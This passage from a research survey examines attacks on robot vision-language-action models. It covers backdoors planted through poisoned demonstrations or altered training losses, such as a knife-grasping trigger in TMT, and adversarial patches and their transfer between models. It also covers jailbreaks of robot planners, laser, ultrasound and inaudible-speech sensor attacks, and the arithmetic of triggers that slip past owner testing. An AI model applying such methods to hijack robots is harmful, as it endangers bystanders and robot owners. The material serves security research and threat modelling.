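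The 79.8% result on the real arm is weaker evidence than it looks, because the unaltered model completed only 29.3% of its tasks and the trigger had little room to lower that rate. In the picking task, INFUSE's score of 88.9% reflects a drop in success from 18% to 2%. The trigger clearly lowered success in all three tasks, but a more capable robot would give a better test.

INFUSE also uses BadVLA's formula to score attacks. The formula counts only failures of the proper task, although INFUSE's poisoned demonstrations contain specific wrong actions. The experiments therefore show that disruption survives a user's fine-tuning, but not whether the robot still performs the actions the attacker chose.

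### FlowHijack and flow-matching models

Flow-matching models such as $\pi_0$ refine random noise into a sequence of actions. If $A_0$ is the noise, $o$ the observation (including the instruction) and $v_\theta$ the direction of movement that the model has learned, the finished action chunk is

$$A_1 = A_0 + \int_0^1 v_\theta(A_\tau, o, \tau)\,d\tau$$

where $\tau$ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the finished actions). An, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *FlowHijack*, attack the learned direction $v_\theta$. Their attacker takes a public copy of $\pi_0$, fine-tunes it with some poisoned demonstrations and an altered loss, and publishes the result as an improved version.

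The altered loss changes the direction only early in the process and only when the trigger is present. The early steps roughly determine where the arm will go, and the later ones refine the movement, so the arm ends up in the wrong place but still moves smoothly. Another term keeps the malicious movement at about normal speed. Without it, the arm jerked in ways that a simple speed limit would catch.

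Unlike BadVLA, this method lets the attacker choose a specific wrong movement. One version pulls the arm toward a fixed pose, and the other adds a small constant error to the correct movement so that the gripper misses. An and colleagues still count every task failed with the trigger present as a successful attack, without subtracting the unaltered model's failures. Their figures don't measure how often the arm reached the fixed pose.

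The FlowHijack paper concentrates on subtle triggers, such as a familiar object in an unusual state. With these triggers, FlowHijack made $\pi_0$ fail in 57.8% to 100% of LIBERO trials. BadVLA, which the paper adapted to $\pi_0$, caused failure in 11.2% to 71.1%, although it reached at least 95% with a conspicuous block of white pixels. The paper suggests that a good vision model learns to represent an object similarly in any orientation, which works against BadVLA's attempt to make the representations differ. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the two methods did about equally well on LIBERO-Object.

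An and colleagues also say that attacks built for token-based models, such as changing the labels in the training data, can't carry over directly to flow-matching models. But GoBA hijacked $\pi_0$, a flow-matching model, with poisoned demonstrations alone. Controlling the training loss seems to allow subtler triggers and smoother motion, but an attacker can plant a backdoor without it.

Fine-tuning on clean data weakened FlowHijack but did not remove it. After 10,000 steps, the failure rate with the trigger had dropped from 100% to 67.7% on LIBERO-Goal and from 73.3% to 55.6% on LIBERO-Spatial. Most of the decline came in the first 5,000 steps, so longer training might not have helped much. Without the trigger, the robot failed only about 4–5% of trials, so the trigger caused most of the remaining failures.

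### Whether a chosen action survives

Huang and colleagues measured persistence by how often the attack still achieved the attacker's goal. For OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Spatial, clean fine-tuning lowered their full method's target success from 86.4% to 77.4% after 1,000 steps and to 73.4% after 5,000. The robot's success at its proper tasks also fell, from 95.2% to 90.2%, which is unexpected after more training on clean data. They note that part of the decline in the attack's success may therefore be a general loss of skill.

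A multi-step hijacking can evidently survive some further training, which the failure counts for INFUSE and FlowHijack couldn't establish. But the test was mild, because the fine-tuning seems to have covered tasks the model could already do, as it did for FlowHijack, whereas a user who adapts a base model usually wants it to learn something new. INFUSE was tested after fine-tuning on new tasks, but only by counting failures. Counting attacker-chosen actions after fine-tuning on new tasks would give better evidence about published base models than any of these results.

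### Attacks that use the victim's own training

All these attackers treat the user's training as a threat to the backdoor, but work outside VLAs suggests that an attacker can also use that training. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) studies vision encoders, which developers use to build VLAs. The attacker implants a backdoor in an encoder and suppresses it before release, so someone who tested the published encoder might find nothing wrong. The victim's fine-tuning then reactivates the backdoor.

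*When the World Lies* (2026) applies a similar idea to world models, which predict how a scene will change when a robot acts. Developers can train a controller on these predictions instead of on a real robot. If an attacker corrupts the world model before distribution, a controller trained on it can acquire the malicious behaviour even though the victim's own data is clean. The attacker never modifies the controller directly, and there is no fixed response to the trigger that later training could erase.

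Both attacks occur at the development stage, and both show that training on clean data does not guarantee a clean model when some of the starting weights came from an outside source. Neither was tested on a VLA, so it is uncertain how well they would work on one.

### Editing published weights directly

An attacker may not need to retrain a model to plant a backdoor in it. In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) showed that commercial AI agents can backdoor vision-language models by editing the weights directly. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) added a triggered output to one language model by changing about 0.0002% of its parameters. The nearest equivalent for a VLA is the simulated bit flips of Zhao and colleagues.

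Direct editing makes a development-stage attack easier, since an attacker needs neither robot demonstrations nor a large training run to produce a corrupt checkpoint. But the corruption may not survive a user's fine-tuning. Tanveer writes that persistence has to be evaluated rather than assumed, and BadVLA's two very different scores support this.

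## Attacks on a deployed robot

An attacker who can't alter a robot's training data or weights can still influence what the robot sees, hears and reads. The damage depends partly on how much the attacker knows about the model. Some attacks need all of the model's weights, others need only a related public model, and a few need no weights.

### Patches and text computed from the victim's weights

Training software calculates how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, then adjusts the weights to lower it. These rates of change are gradients. An attacker who has the weights can run the same calculation with the weights fixed and adjust the pixels of an adversarial patch instead. In general form, the attacker looks for

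$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(o,\ell,a),\,T}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid o \oplus_T \delta,\ \ell),\ a\big)\Big]$$

Here $\delta$ is the patch, $o \oplus_T \delta$ is a camera image with the patch pasted in after a random rotation and skew $T$, $a$ is the correct action, and $\mathcal{L}$ is a loss that is low when the attack succeeds. Averaging over many images and instructions gives one patch that works throughout a task, and the random rotations help it work from different angles.

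Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, adapted this method to VLAs. They point out that simply making the model choose a wrong bin may achieve little. In OpenVLA, neighbouring bins for each of an action's seven numbers differ by only about 0.007, so the arm may move almost as before. Their main untargeted loss therefore takes account of how far the action moves. Let $\bar a_i$ be the average of the bins for number $i$, weighted by the model's probabilities, and $a_i^{\text{far}}$ the end of the range farthest from the correct value. The loss is

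$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i \big(\bar a_i - a_i^{\text{far}}\big)^2$$

A second untargeted loss turns the hand away from its correct direction of travel. The targeted loss raises the probability of a value the attacker chose for one or more of the seven numbers. A patch trained with the targeted loss could push the arm steadily to the left, perhaps knocking the cup off the table. Handing the cup to a particular person, however, would take a changing sequence of movements.

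Wang, Han and colleagues report increases in the failure rate of up to 100% in simulation and 43% on a real robot. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives average success rates on LIBERO for the same attacks when the attacker has full access to OpenVLA. The success rate was 76.5% with no patch and 71.7% with a patch of random noise. It fell to 10.3% with the direction attack, 6.9% with the targeted attack and zero with the strongest version of the action-size attack. Since random noise had little effect, the pattern on the patch matters far more than the part of the scene it hides.

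Other teams have had very different results with these attacks. In *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) re-ran the direction attack on the OpenVLA fine-tuned for LIBERO-Spatial, and the robot failed 99.1% of trials. In *VLA-Hijack*, Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) attacked a model of the same kind, and the robot failed 55.4% of trials. The gap is wider for patches computed from real-world recordings and then tested in simulation. Lu, Yu and colleagues report that the robot never succeeded under the strongest action-size attack, while Fu and colleagues found that the attack did little more harm than random noise. Differences in patch placement or computation time might explain this. The disagreement matters because both teams use these attacks as the baseline for new ones, and a poorly reproduced baseline makes a new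 attack look better.

Text attacks follow the same logic. Because OpenVLA's actions are tokens, making it perform a chosen movement is mathematically the same problem as making a language model produce a chosen phrase. If $a^\dagger$ is the chosen action and $\mathcal{S}$ the set of strings the attacker may add to the instruction, the attacker looks for

$$s^* = \arg\max_{s\in\mathcal{S}}\; \log \pi_\theta(a^\dagger \mid o,\ \ell \oplus s)$$

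where $\ell \oplus s$ is the instruction with the extra text. A pixel can change by a tiny amount but a word can't, so here the gradient only suggests which substitutions are worth trying. Jones and colleagues (2025) brought this kind of attack to VLAs from work on jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a language model past its safeguards, as Lu, Chen and colleagues, in *Phantom Menace*, note. The model reads the instruction afresh at every step, so added text stays in force for the whole task without anything in the scene. But the attacker has to control the instruction, which a visitor to the shop normally doesn't.

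### From public weights to private models

If the owner of the shop-window arm has fine-tuned OpenVLA and kept the result private, an attacker can compute a patch on the public model and hope that it also works on the private one. In this transfer attack, the public model is called the surrogate and the private one the victim. A patch optimized with a loss on the surrogate's actions tends to transfer badly, because models represent actions in different ways. Newer attacks instead target the features that a vision encoder computes.

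Lu, Yu and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to expect changes in features to transfer. Let $z$ and $g$ be the features that the surrogate and the victim compute from the same image, and suppose that $g = zA + e$ for some matrix $A$ and a small remainder $e$. If a patch changes the surrogate's features by $\Delta z$ and the remainder by at most $\varepsilon$, then

$$\lVert \Delta g \rVert_2 \;\ge\; \sigma_{\min}(A)\,\lVert \Delta z \rVert_2 - \varepsilon$$

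where $\sigma_{\min}(A)$ is the smallest factor by which $A$ stretches any vector. A large enough change in the surrogate must then cause some change in the victim.

The guarantee is weaker than it looks. In their measurements, a linear map explained about 65% of the variation in the target model's features, which they interpret as a shared low-dimensional subspace. If the two models share only a few directions, $A$ probably shrinks the others almost to nothing, so $\sigma_{\min}(A)$ is close to zero and the bound is very weak. The bound also covers only features, and the robot might choose much the same action from different features, so only experiments can show whether a patch transfers.

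Three attacks give a reasonable idea of how broadly patches work. UPA-RFAS (Lu, Yu and colleagues) pushes the features of the patched image away from those of the original. It is also designed to draw the model's attention to the patch and disrupt the link between image and instruction. VLA-Hijack is designed to make the model mistake the patch for the robot's arm. *TAPDreamer* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) attacks world action models, which learn to predict both the robot's actions and how the scene will change.

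| Attack and surrogate | Victim | Success without patch | Success with patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| UPA-RFAS, from OpenVLA fine-tuned on LIBERO-Long | OpenVLA-OFT, one model for all four LIBERO groups | 98.3% | 5.8% |
| Same | OpenVLA-OFT, a separate model for each group | 97.0% | 43.5% |
| Same | $\pi_0$ | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| VLA-Hijack, from OpenVLA fine-tuned on LIBERO-Spatial | OpenVLA fine-tuned on the other three groups | 71.3% | 0.1% |
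| Same | UniVLA, four models | 95.0% | 26.5% |
| Same | CronusVLA, four models | 91.8% | 79.0% |
| TAPDreamer, from a public vision encoder | FastWAM on LIBERO | 97.7% | 0% |
| Same | DreamWAM on LIBERO, two versions | 97.5% and 97.7% | 1.5% and 1.0% |
| Same | Motus on RoboTwin, another simulated benchmark | 86.6% | 10.6% |

Within the OpenVLA family, fine-tuning a private copy gives an owner only partial protection. Results for the separate OpenVLA-OFT models vary widely around their 43.5% average. On LIBERO-Long, the task group the surrogate was trained on, the patch cut success from 94% to 3%, and several of the older attacks did equally well. On LIBERO-Spatial, the patch left success at 66%. An attacker therefore benefits from knowing the victim's tasks as well as which model it was fine-tuned from.

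UPA-RFAS lowered the success rate by only six percentage points against $\pi_0$, which has a different architecture and training data. Lu, Yu and colleagues call this the strongest result among the attacks they compared, but they don't report a random-patch control for $\pi_0$. In the tests of Xu, Koh and colleagues, random patches on both cameras raised $\pi_0$'s average failure rate by about five points. Much of the six-point drop may therefore come from having any patch in the camera images.

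The only real-robot test of UPA-RFAS is small. The robot failed every patched run of three tasks, with the patch in several positions, but Lu, Yu and colleagues give no success rate for a harmless patch of the same size. The results they label "physical" come from simulation, using patches computed from real-world recordings. With those patches, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate was 40.3% for the single-model version and 61.5% for the separate models.

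In an ablation on the separate models, removing the part of the loss that displaces features raised the victim's success rate from 61.5% to 85.8%. Removing the attention or instruction component raised it by only one or two points, so these more elaborate parts of the method seem to contribute little.

### Why some patches cross between models

VLA-Hijack starts from the observation that patches computed to disrupt actions often look like parts of a robot arm. Fu and colleagues infer that a VLA must locate its own arm in the image before it can plan a movement. Their patch weakens the features of the real arm and imitates those of an arm elsewhere in the image, so the model plans from the wrong starting point. Xu, Koh and colleagues noticed the same resemblance but suggest that the vision encoder may simply have overfitted to the arm's appearance, because an arm is in nearly every training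 image.

A control experiment in VLA-Hijack favours the second explanation, at least for OpenVLA. Fu and colleagues pasted in an ordinary picture of a robot arm, and the failure rate of the OpenVLA model trained on LIBERO-Spatial rose from 16.0% to 66.2%. Random noise raised it only to 26.8%. But the picture barely affected the corresponding UniVLA model, whose failure rate rose from 2.4% to 4.8%, or CronusVLA, whose rate rose from 7.4% to 8.2%. This suggests that VLAs do not all depend on finding their arm in the same way.

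The success against UniVLA may also be partly due to shared ancestry. UniVLA represents actions differently from OpenVLA, but both start from the Prismatic vision-language model, so their encoders began with the same weights. An attack may transfer easily between two models that process images in nearly the same way, even if their outputs look unrelated. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026) exploits such shared ancestry to attack the victim model.

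Ancestry doesn't fully explain the results, since CronusVLA resisted VLA-Hijack well even though it adapts the kind of single-image policy that OpenVLA represents, extending it to read several recent images. A patch computed on the victim's own weights wasn't always the most effective either. Fu and colleagues found that the UniVLA model for LIBERO-Goal failed 63.8% of trials with a patch computed on that same model, but 78.0% with one computed on the LIBERO-Object version. This can happen because the attack optimises the patch to disrupt the model's features, rather than directly to make it fail the task.

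VLA-Hijack still worked when Fu and colleagues computed the patch from real-world recordings. In simulation, this patch caused an average failure rate of 63.7% across the 12 models, compared with 18–21% for the attacks of Wang, Han and colleagues. These results show that the patch worked even though the simulated scenes looked different from the recordings, but not that a printed copy would make a real arm fail.

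TAPDreamer explicitly relies on victims sharing a public encoder. The attacker needs full access to that encoder's weights, six images from one task and knowledge of how the robot's software prepares its camera images, but no actions, task rewards or weights from the rest of the victim's model. The attacker computes a patch that makes the encoder's output for a patched image as different as possible from its output for the original. The patch transfers between different control systems that use the encoder.

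FastWAM failed all 2,000 LIBERO trials with TAPDreamer's patch but succeeded in 81.5% with a random patch of the same size. Lu, Jiang and colleagues traced the effect to the encoder's attention layer, which combines information from different parts of an image. With TAPDreamer's patch, 79% of the change in the encoder's final output lay outside the patch's own area, compared with about 1% for a random patch. The change TAPDreamer caused was also nearly identical across scenes, which helps explain why one patch worked on so many tasks.

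The same paper gives the clearest evidence that the encoder matters. Lu, Jiang and colleagues took patches computed on VLAs with UPA-RFAS and with the action-size attack of Wang, Han and colleagues, and tried them on FastWAM, which uses a different encoder. The robot's task success rate was 76.6% and 75.9% respectively, only about five points lower than with random noise.

Even when an attacker has the right encoder, the rest of the model can limit the attack's effect. Xu, Koh and colleagues computed separate patches for each victim model from its own encoders. OpenVLA failed every LIBERO trial, but OpenVLA-OFT failed 64.8% of trials on average and $\pi_0$ failed 46.1%. The latter two models also use a wrist camera, and $\pi_0$ had wrist images in its original training data. They suggest that this variety made $\pi_0$ more robust. The models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't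 show how much the extra camera helped.

TAPDreamer also has the best physical results of the three transfer attacks. With 50 trials per condition on an SO-101 arm, FastWAM's success rate fell from 92% to zero. DreamWAM's fell from 80% to 20% with the patch made for FastWAM. However, the paper's ethics statement says that all experiments took place in simulation and that the attack altered the model's input images. The statement looks like a mistake, since the paper describes the real arm in detail, but it is still unclear whether the patch was printed or inserted into the camera images by software. The difference matters because an attacker who can only reach the table would need a printed patch to work.

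### When the attacker gives the instructions

The robot's user can attack it without placing anything in its surroundings. A user who jailbreaks a robot usually wants it to do something its maker tried to prevent, and the likely victims are other people, whereas a patch in the shop window harms the owner. Users can also rephrase a request many times in private.

Robey and colleagues introduced RoboPAIR in 2024 to automate the search for instructions that bypass the safeguards of a robot's language model. They tested it with full access to Dolphins, a self-driving model (white-box), partial access to a wheeled Jackal robot with GPT-4o as its planner (gray-box), and query-only access to a Unitree Go2 robot dog that used GPT-3.5 (black-box). RoboPAIR bypassed the safeguards in all three settings, often with a 100% success rate.

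The experiment shows that an attacker doesn't need the model's weights to jailbreak such a robot. It can't show how much white-box access would have helped, because each setting used a different robot and model. The success rates were also so high that extra access could have raised them only a little.

A jailbroken chatbot produces harmful text, but a robot must also turn its planner's output into movement. Liu and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should follow an attack through planning and action to the final state of the environment. BadRobot, a 2024 attack that works through ordinary spoken interaction, showed that a model may refuse a harmful request in words and still output the commands to carry it out, so a safety test that checks only the verbal reply can pass a dangerous robot.

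Jailbreaks mainly concern planners built on language models that developers have trained to refuse some requests. Developers train most VLAs with a behaviour-cloning loss, which has no term for refusal. Unless they add a safeguard, an ordinary instruction may be enough to make a VLA do something harmful, provided it has the skill to do it.

Other attackers can alter instructions on their way to the robot. SABER makes small edits to a VLA's instruction to degrade the robot's behavior, without using the model's weights. The owner of the shop-window arm might type a normal request and not know that the model received a slightly different one. This attacker could be the supplier of an app the owner uses to control the arm, and is neither the user nor a visitor to the shop.

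LIBERO is a poor test of attacks that alter a robot's instruction, because in many of its tasks the robot can tell what to do from the scene alone. When Lu, Chen and colleagues removed the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 97.6% of LIBERO-Object trials, but in only 10.2% of trials on LIBERO-Goal, where the same scene can call for different tasks. A model that keeps working after an attacker alters its instruction may therefore be ignoring the instruction.

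### Signs, lasers and inaudible sound

People who only share the robot's space can also use text, by putting it where a camera will see it. CHAI does this with misleading signs, which could redirect a model that took them for commands. It was tested on simulated drones and driving, and on a real robotic vehicle. The attack can work even when the camera image is accurate, because it exploits the model's tendency to follow text in the scene.

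A sign doesn't depend on an exact pattern of pixels, so it can work from a wider range of angles and distances than a patch, as long as its text stays legible. But staff can read the sign too, and it works only on a model that reads text in images and acts on it.

In *Phantom Menace*, Lu, Chen and colleagues studied six attacks on a robot's cameras and two on its microphones. The attacker interferes with the sensors, knows nothing about the model's architecture, weights or training data, and can't alter its digital inputs. Lasers and projectors can blind a camera or add patterns to its image, while electromagnetic interference can corrupt the image on its way from the sensor. Ultrasound can make a camera's stabiliser compensate for movement that never happened, which blurs the picture. It can also drown out a spoken instruction or add one that people nearby can't hear.

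The attacks were run on a real Franka arm that picked up a block and put it down. Each model was first fine-tuned on an hour of recordings. The table gives the number of successes in ten trials.

| Interference | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | $\pi_0$ | $\pi_0$-FAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Laser blinding | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Light projection | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Coloured strips from electromagnetic interference | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
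| Truncated images from electromagnetic interference | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coloured strips from a laser | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Ultrasonic blur | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Drowned-out speech | 0 | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| Added speech | 3 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

The robot succeeded in only 12 of 240 trials under the camera attacks. This is the strongest physical evidence for any attack that needs no knowledge of the model, even though each condition had only ten trials. The arm dropped objects, hit its surroundings, picked up the wrong things or moved erratically. These failures were mostly untargeted, as expected when the robot can hardly see.

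For some camera attacks, the simulated and real results differ widely, although Lu, Chen and colleagues write that the two agree closely. Under the strongest light projection, $\pi_0$ succeeded in 77.0–97.8% of simulated trials, depending on the LIBERO group, but in only one trial in ten on the real arm. Electromagnetic interference, which adds coloured strips to the camera image, had almost no effect on OpenVLA-OFT in simulation, but the model failed every real trial. Simulation greatly understated these attacks, whereas researchers usually worry that it exaggerates them. The real models had learned one task from an hour of data, which may have made them more fragile than the LIBERO versions.

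Simulated and real-world results agree better for attacks through the microphone. Added speech telling the robot not to move reduced OpenVLA-OFT's success rate to between zero and 7.0% in simulation and to zero in reality, while both versions of $\pi_0$ mostly continued their tasks. Lu, Chen and colleagues attribute this difference to OpenVLA-OFT's closer attention to language. A robot that follows its owner's instructions more closely may also be more likely to follow an attacker's. Inaudible speech effectively lets a bystander instruct the robot as if they were its user.

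### What physical presence demands

Patch attacks are easier in simulation than on a real robot. In simulation, software usually pastes the patch into each image at full brightness, and nothing passes in front of it. On a real table, how the patch looks depends on the printer, the light and the camera, and the robot's own arm may cover it. Liu and colleagues list viewing angle, distance, occlusion, lighting and movement among the constraints on a physical attack.

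Distance severely limits patch attacks because the share of the image that an object fills falls with the square of its distance. The patches in UPA-RFAS normally cover 5% of the image. With patches computed from real-world recordings, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate was 61.5% at that size and 79.8% at 3%. A patch that fills 5% of the image would fill only 3% if it were about 29% farther away. TAPDreamer's attack weakens even more sharply as the patch shrinks. FastWAM succeeded in 3.9% of trials when the patch covered 3.96% of the model's input and in 65.6% when it covered 3.35%. Moving the patch only about 9% farther away would shrink it by that much. These estimates rely on results from patches made for each size, and an existing patch that appears smaller than intended could be less effective.

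The percentages can also understate how conspicuous a patch is. TAPDreamer's standard patch covers 6.5% of the input on LIBERO, but that input combines two camera views, and the patch appears in only one. It fills 13% of that view, so the staff of a shop would probably notice it.

A patch's effect also depends on the camera's viewpoint. A flat patch on a table looks half as tall to a camera 30 degrees above the surface as it does from directly overhead. Randomly rotating the patch while computing it helps with this. UPA-RFAS also varied the patch's position, which may be why it worked from several places in its small real-world test. TAPDreamer used a fixed position, and when Lu, Jiang and colleagues moved its patch to another corner of the image, FastWAM succeeded in 93.5–95.0% of trials, about as often as with a random patch. An attacker would therefore need to know where the camera points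 and keep the patch in the right place.

Wrist cameras make attacks with a printed patch harder, because their view changes whenever the arm moves. Xu, Koh and colleagues couldn't work out how one patch should appear in both cameras at each moment, so they gave each camera its own patch. A visitor can't reproduce that setup with a single sheet of paper on the table. A patch would have to move with the gripper to stay fixed in a wrist camera's image, for instance by being stuck to the lens, and putting it there requires access to the robot itself.

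Finally, most patch experiments keep the patch in view for the entire task. When Lu, Jiang and colleagues removed their patch after 20 rounds of planning, the robot's commands recovered quickly and it completed some of the tasks. Some effects, such as a dropped cup, remain even if the arm returns to its course. *Beyond Patch Removal* (2026) focuses on effects that outlast the patch. An attacker with a laser might be able to make the arm drop a cup by switching the laser on for a few seconds, whereas an attacker with a printed patch has to leave it where the staff can find it.

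## Why the stage matters for a threat model

A printed patch, an altered instruction and a backdoor can all make a robot break a cup. The argument for recording in a threat model when the attack began usually rests on four claims. First, attacks on development and deployment require different capabilities, so different attackers can carry them out. Second, ordinary testing reveals little about a backdoor. Third, one altered checkpoint can reach many robots. Fourth, training can teach a robot behaviour that an attacker could rarely elicit from an unaltered model by manipulating its inputs.

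If all of this holds, a threat model that omits the stage does not establish who the attacker is, whether the owner's tests count as evidence, how many robots are at risk or how much control the attacker can gain. However, the evidence is stronger for some of these claims than for others, and the claim about what training can teach has weakened during 2026.

### Who can act, and when

To interfere with development, an attacker has to change something used to build the model, such as its training data, whereas most attacks on a deployed robot require only a way to influence its inputs, such as what its camera sees or the instructions it receives. Few people have both kinds of access. For example, a visitor to a shop that uses a robot arm can't edit the training set, and the person who recorded the training demonstrations may never learn where the arm is used.

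The stage of an attack doesn't always determine what the attacker can do. Bit flips would change the weights of a running robot, and an employee who fine-tunes the model may also stand beside the arm every day. A threat model therefore still has to list the attacker's capabilities. Liu and colleagues would include access to the robot's messages, credentials or network links, as well as physical proximity, both of which the terms "white-box" and "black-box" tend to hide.

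The stage also affects how far an attacker can adapt, which a list of the attacker's capabilities alone does not show. An attacker who supplies training demonstrations must decide months in advance what should go wrong, usually without seeing the finished robot or getting a second try. An attacker who visits the deployed robot can watch the arm, try one object and come back with another.

### What ordinary tests leave out

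Suppose a fraction $p$ of scenes contain a backdoor's trigger, and the owner runs $n$ independent test trials. The chance that the trigger appears in at least one of them is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If the trigger appears in one scene out of 10,000, an owner who runs 500 trials has about a 5% chance of encountering it. Even then, the owner would see only one failed trial, and the original OpenVLA fails nearly a quarter of its LIBERO trials without any attack. Liu and colleagues conclude that success on clean tasks doesn't show that a model is trustworthy, because attackers optimise good backdoors to preserve that success.

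Clean tests reveal little about either backdoors or adversarial patches. An OpenVLA model that no one has tampered with can pass every clean test and still fail when a patch comes into view. But an owner who has the weights can compute patches against the model and measure the damage, because the attacker's method needs no secret. To test for a backdoor in the same way, the owner would need the trigger, which only the attacker knows. Testing therefore separates development-stage backdoors from deployment-stage patches only if it includes the attacks an owner could run, not just the usual clean tests.

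### Triggers that nobody has to bring

A backdoor does nothing until its trigger appears, so an attack made during development can also depend on access to the robot at deployment. If the trigger is a rare object or phrase, someone has to get it to the robot, and the threat model should specify who.

If a backdoor's trigger is an everyday object, it may appear without an attacker placing it there. *TMT* (2026) includes a demonstration on a real arm instructed to put a carrot in a pot. With an eggplant in view, the backdoored model instead made the arm grasp a knife and move it toward the middle of the workspace. This is a single recorded example with no success rate, but a cook could unknowingly trigger the same backdoor by leaving an eggplant in view.

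An attacker who relies on the trigger appearing by chance needs one that is rare enough to be missed in the owner's tests but common enough to appear in daily use. This is feasible because robots perform far more tasks in use than in testing. Over $m$ tasks in use, the trigger should appear about $mp$ times. An arm that does 1,000 tasks a day does 365,000 in a year, so the trigger that had only a 5% chance of appearing in the tests would appear about 36 times. A trigger present in one scene out of 100 would almost certainly have appeared during testing.

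These calculations assume that the test scenes resemble those where the robot is deployed and that the model responds to every copy of the trigger object. The second assumption is doubtful, since models with the GoBA backdoor usually ignored an object of the wrong size. The attacker also cannot control when the robot misbehaves, which would be a serious drawback for someone who wants one particular parcel but would matter little to someone who wants to ruin a product's reputation.

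### How far one attack spreads

A publisher who hides a backdoor in a popular checkpoint only has to do it once, because every download copies the backdoor. The number of copies in which it still works depends on users' fine-tuning, which removed most of BadVLA's effect but little of INFUSE's.

This argument depends on a shared checkpoint, though, and much of the development stage doesn't involve one. Poisoned demonstrations that a contractor records for a single client compromise that client's robots and perhaps no others. Conversely, some attacks on robots in use could spread widely. A company whose app passes instructions to thousands of robot arms could alter all of those instructions, and so could an intruder in a cloud service that many robots consult.

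Transferable patches, such as the one Fu and colleagues computed, are another counterexample. Anyone could post such an image online, and it could be shared as easily as a checkpoint. But someone would have to print a copy for each robot, put it in view and keep it there. Such a patch also mainly causes failure, and making many robots do one chosen thing is harder.

The number of robots at risk depends on what they share, such as weights, a vision encoder, an app or a server, and on what the attacker must repeat for each robot. The stage of an attack gives only a rough idea of this number, so a threat model should state it separately.

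### Both kinds of attack under one protocol

Researchers have mostly tested backdoors and input attacks in separate papers, with different models and tasks. In *AttackVLA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran six input attacks and three backdoors on the same three models, using the four usual LIBERO task suites. They found that existing attacks mostly made robots fail or freeze, and built their own backdoor, BackdoorVLA, to make a robot carry out a long sequence of actions chosen by the attacker.

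BackdoorVLA poisons a small share of the demonstrations for each task, 4% in the main experiments. The attacker adds an ordinary object to the images and a short phrase to the instruction, then replaces the recorded actions with a chosen sequence. As in other poisoning attacks, ordinary training on the mix of altered and unaltered demonstrations implants the backdoor. When the robot is in use, the object and phrase together trigger the chosen sequence.

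The table gives averages over the four task groups for seven of the attacks.

| Attack | Stage | What counts as success | OpenVLA | SpatialVLA | $\pi_0$-FAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action-size patch | Deployment | Task fails | 100% | 39% | Not tested |
| Targeted patch | Deployment | Task fails | 100% | 55% | 25% |
| FreezeVLA, altered images | Deployment | Arm stays still | 95% | 73% | 60% |
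| RoboGCG, added text | Deployment | Arm stays still | 79% | 7% | 0% |
| BadVLA, physical trigger | Development | Task fails | 98% | 98% | 99% |
| DropVLA, visual trigger | Development | Arm stays still | 97% | 74% | 94% |
| BackdoorVLA | Development | Robot carries out the attacker's sequence | 75% | 52% | 43% or 48% |

BackdoorVLA reports headline success rates of about 76%, 52% and 43%. Its detailed results list 75.4% for OpenVLA and two different values for $\pi_0$-FAST at the same poisoning rate, 43.2% and 48.2%. Success was much lower on the long tasks, averaging 28% over the three models. On a real Franka arm running $\pi_0$-FAST, the backdoor produced the attacker's sequence in 50% of trials. Without the trigger, the robot completed its proper task in 60% of trials.

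Taken at face value, the study supports the claim about training. Backdoors worked on all three models, while most of the input attacks weakened on models other than OpenVLA. Only a backdoor made the robot carry out a whole task the attacker had chosen. Li, Zhao and colleagues argue that this is because a backdoor lets a model learn actions beyond its original capabilities.

Despite the shared protocol, the comparison is still quite unequal. Most importantly, the study did not test whether any input attack could make the robot perform a chosen task. The targeted patch and RoboGCG both aim at particular movements, but the study counted only failures for one and motionless arms for the other. It therefore shows what these attacks did to the robots, but not whether an input attack with BackdoorVLA's goal would have succeeded.

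The failure counts also include ordinary failures. The targeted patch "succeeded" in 25% of trials on $\pi_0$-FAST, but the version backdoored with BackdoorVLA failed 24.5% of trials with no trigger present. On the real arm, a printed patch "succeeded" in 42.5% of trials, and the backdoored model failed 40% of its clean trials. These aren't proper controls, because an unaltered model may well fail less often than a backdoored one, but they suggest that the patch may have done very little in either setting.

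The attackers' powers differ too. The patch attackers read the weights and change nothing in training. BackdoorVLA's attacker writes part of the training set and later has to control both the scene and the instruction. Li, Zhao and colleagues found that the backdoor strengthened and then faded during training, and they chose each model's training length partly by how well the attack worked. An attacker who only supplies data couldn't make that choice.

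Finally, the attacker's sequences in simulation came from the same benchmark as the proper tasks, and those on the real arm were ordinary pick-and-place movements. BackdoorVLA made robots perform these sequences in place of the proper tasks, but it did not show that they had learned a skill they would otherwise have lacked.

### Input attacks that redirect whole tasks

Two studies from 2026 designed input attacks to make the robot complete a task the attacker chose, a goal that *AttackVLA* had not given its input attacks. In *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues (2026) redirected robots by changing a few characters of the instruction. The attacker alters the instruction once, before the task begins, and changes nothing else. The altered instruction has to stay close to the original and can't mention the attacker's task.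 A trial counts as a success only if the robot completes the attacker's task and fails the user's.

The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on seven of nine models, changing an average of 3.4 characters. On $\pi_0$-FAST, the success rate was 95.6%. RoboGCG's 0% success rate on the same model in *AttackVLA* is therefore weak evidence of how well that model resists altered text in general.

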